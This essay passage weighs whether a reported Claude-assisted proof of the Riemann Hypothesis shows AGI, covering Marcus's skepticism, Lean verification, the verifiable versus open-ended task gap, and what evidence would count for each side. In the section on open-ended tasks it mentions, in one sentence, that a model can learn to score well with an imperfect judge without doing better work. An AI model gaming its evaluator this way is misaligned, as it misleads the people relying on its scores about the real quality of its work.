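Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus argued that AGI would not have needed him. Alpöge's own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), gives Claude more of the credit. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".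 Needing a collaborator is weak evidence against general intelligence, since human mathematicians often need one. A better argument for Marcus's conclusion is that even a proof found without help would have shown ability in only one field.

Symbolic methods contributed to the new proof. Without Lean, people would have had little reason to trust an argument that none of them had followed, and Lean may also have helped Claude by rejecting wrong steps. But Lean supplies the rules of logic and a library of established mathematics, while the ideas for the proof came from Alpöge and a language model. The result supports using symbolic methods to check a network's work more than it supports Marcus's plan to reason with structured knowledge about the everyday world.

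### Tasks that no program can mark

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof should give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs do not. The hypothesis is proved by the ordinary standard of correctness. Their complaint still matters to the ceiling claim, because a program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it gives people insight.

Marcus had raised the same problem in February 2025, when he linked progress in mathematics and coding to verified data. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (2026), Neuroskeptic asks what the mathematical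 results mean for a neuroscientist, whose work depends on experiments and data and has no equivalent of a proof.

The gap may only reflect where developers have concentrated reinforcement learning. Patel mentioned that researchers already use language models to judge other models' answers, which might extend reinforcement learning to essays or business plans. But a model can learn to score well with an imperfect judge without doing better work. Some of the gap may also be only apparent, because progress is harder to measure when nobody can say exactly what counts as a good answer. In AAAI's survey, 75% of those who answered a question about evaluation agreed that a lack of rigour in testing AI was holding research back.

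The ceiling claim will become more plausible if the gap persists while companies spend heavily on open-ended training. If better judges and more varied practice close the gap, Marcus will have mistaken a temporary limit of the training data for a limit of the method.

### What would count against each side

Marcus has said he would be impressed by an AI that could watch a new film that was not in its training data and explain why the characters acted as they did, why a line was funny or what was ironic about a scene. He proposed this test in 2014, and he told Hoffmann that language models might sometimes get the answers roughly right, but far less reliably than an average person. A general-purpose model that matched ordinary viewers on many new films, without a separate store of structured knowledge, would count heavily against his version of the ceiling claim.

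Sutskever would be proved wrong if a model trained by today's methods learned an unfamiliar skill from about as much practice as a person needs, or if a hundredfold increase in scale did transform everything. Sutton's view would be less plausible if a model trained mostly on human writing became as capable as people in new situations without learning from its own experience.

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The experiment would test Russell's claim that machines need a breakthrough before they can accumulate new concepts and theories. Success with existing methods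 would refute that claim, but failure might only mean that too little text survives from before 1911.

Supporters of scaling also need to say what would count against their premise. It would be weaker if, after another hundredfold increase in compute and ordinary improvements, models still invented facts as often as before and needed far more examples than people do. It would also be weaker if a small laboratory overtook the largest ones with a new learning principle, or if a general-purpose hybrid system with the same compute beat language-model agents at tasks its designers had not prepared it for.

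A missed date would be weaker evidence. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, said in November 2026 that "Minimal AGI" had a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, and gave 65% as a provisional estimate. If it hasn't arrived by then, Legg's forecast will look worse, but existing methods might still succeed a few years later. Arrival before 2028 wouldn't show that existing methods were enough either, since it might have depended on a new idea.

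The hardest case to judge would be a large language model that reached human-level generality after researchers had added continual learning, because both sides would count it as evidence for their view. A fair ruling would depend on whether the learning method combined existing techniques or relied on a new principle.
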